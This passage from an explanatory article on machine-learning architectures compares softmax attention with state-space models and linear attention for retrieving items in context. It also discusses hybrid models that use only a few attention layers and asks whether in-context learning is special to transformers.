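Attention has a much larger advantage when the network must find an input by its content. Softmax attention can find the right item among $R$ items with distinct keys using a width of about $\log R$, while the state-space models covered by the proof need a width of roughly $R$. For example, seven binary digits are enough to give 128 items different keys, but a state that must store the items separately needs space for all 128.

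Short keys resemble one another, so the network also has to ignore near matches, and softmax makes this possible. For example, suppose a query has a similarity of 1 with the right key and 0.3 with each of 31 others. If the weights are simply proportional to similarity, the right item gets $1/(1+31\times0.3)$, or about 10% of the total. If the network multiplies the similarities by 10 and applies softmax, the right item gets

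$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+31\,e^{3}}\approx 97\%$$

Arda and colleagues prove that linear attention with a fixed depth can't do this job well at any width. Lindqvist and Orvieto's networks retrieved thousands of pairs, but on a different task. Those networks could learn their own representation of every token, and they only had to choose the right token from a vocabulary. In the regression task, the keys are fixed and short, and an error in retrieving the input directly affects the numerical prediction.

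The theorems concern what networks can represent, not what they learn in training, and the lower bound for state-space models covers only a simplified class. But experiments with two-layer networks agreed with the theorems. As the number of items rose from 8 to 128, the width a transformer needed to perform well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

### A few attention layers are enough

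If attention is mainly needed for finding things, a model shouldn't need it in every layer. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid, which uses attention in only 7% of its layers, supports this. It outperformed the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. A version trained further on long texts answered phone-book questions perfectly, even in books of more than 150,000 tokens. The team predicts that the hybrid can generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer when contexts are long.

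On MMLU with five examples, the hybrid scored below the transformer until both had trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens. Its long-context versions also had difficulty with three tests that required combining information from several documents.

Several developers have since built hybrids, such as the DNA model Evo2, usually by placing an occasional softmax layer among layers of linear attention. Exact recall remains a concern in these models. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) is about turning a trained transformer into a hybrid, which takes less compute than training one from scratch, and treats the choice of which softmax layers to keep as a key question. According to *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), long-range recall depends disproportionately on a small set of softmax layers, and fine-tuning a hybrid on step-by-step reasoning can damage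 that recall.

The other layers also contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid models, linear-attention layers construct the query that the softmax layers then use to search the context.

### Is in-context learning special to transformers?

The claim that attention adds something could mean that only transformers can learn in context, that they do it better than other architectures, or that they made large-scale training affordable.

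Mamba, which has no attention layers, learned few-shot tasks from ordinary text, so in-context learning does not require a transformer. There is no direct evidence on whether the older LSTM could do the same at the scale of large language models. LSTMs tested in 2018 and 2020 failed to use distant text, which suggests that a larger one would have been a poor few-shot learner, but those models were far smaller than GPT-3.

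Transformers learn better from context than networks without attention when the task requires finding a specific item among many. Both theory and experiments support this advantage, which is large. It doesn't extend to every kind of in-context learning, because sometimes a network needs only a summary of the examples. Hybrids with only a few attention layers also do at least as well as transformers. The benefit of attention therefore depends on what is in the prompt. Five examples of a familiar task require little retrieval, while a list of 200 invented words with their meanings requires a great deal.

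Transformers are more practical to train than LSTMs. During training, an LSTM has to process a text one step at a time, while a transformer can process all the positions at once. Transformers can also learn from far fewer examples. In an experiment by Jelassi and colleagues, they learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best network with a fixed-size state needed, and an LSTM didn't learn the task at all.

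But training can be made parallel without attention. Irie and Gershman point out that researchers proposed similar recurrent networks years before Mamba, including the Quasi-RNN in 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Nobody knows whether a Quasi-RNN as large as GPT-3 would have learned from its prompts, because developers used transformers for their largest training runs.
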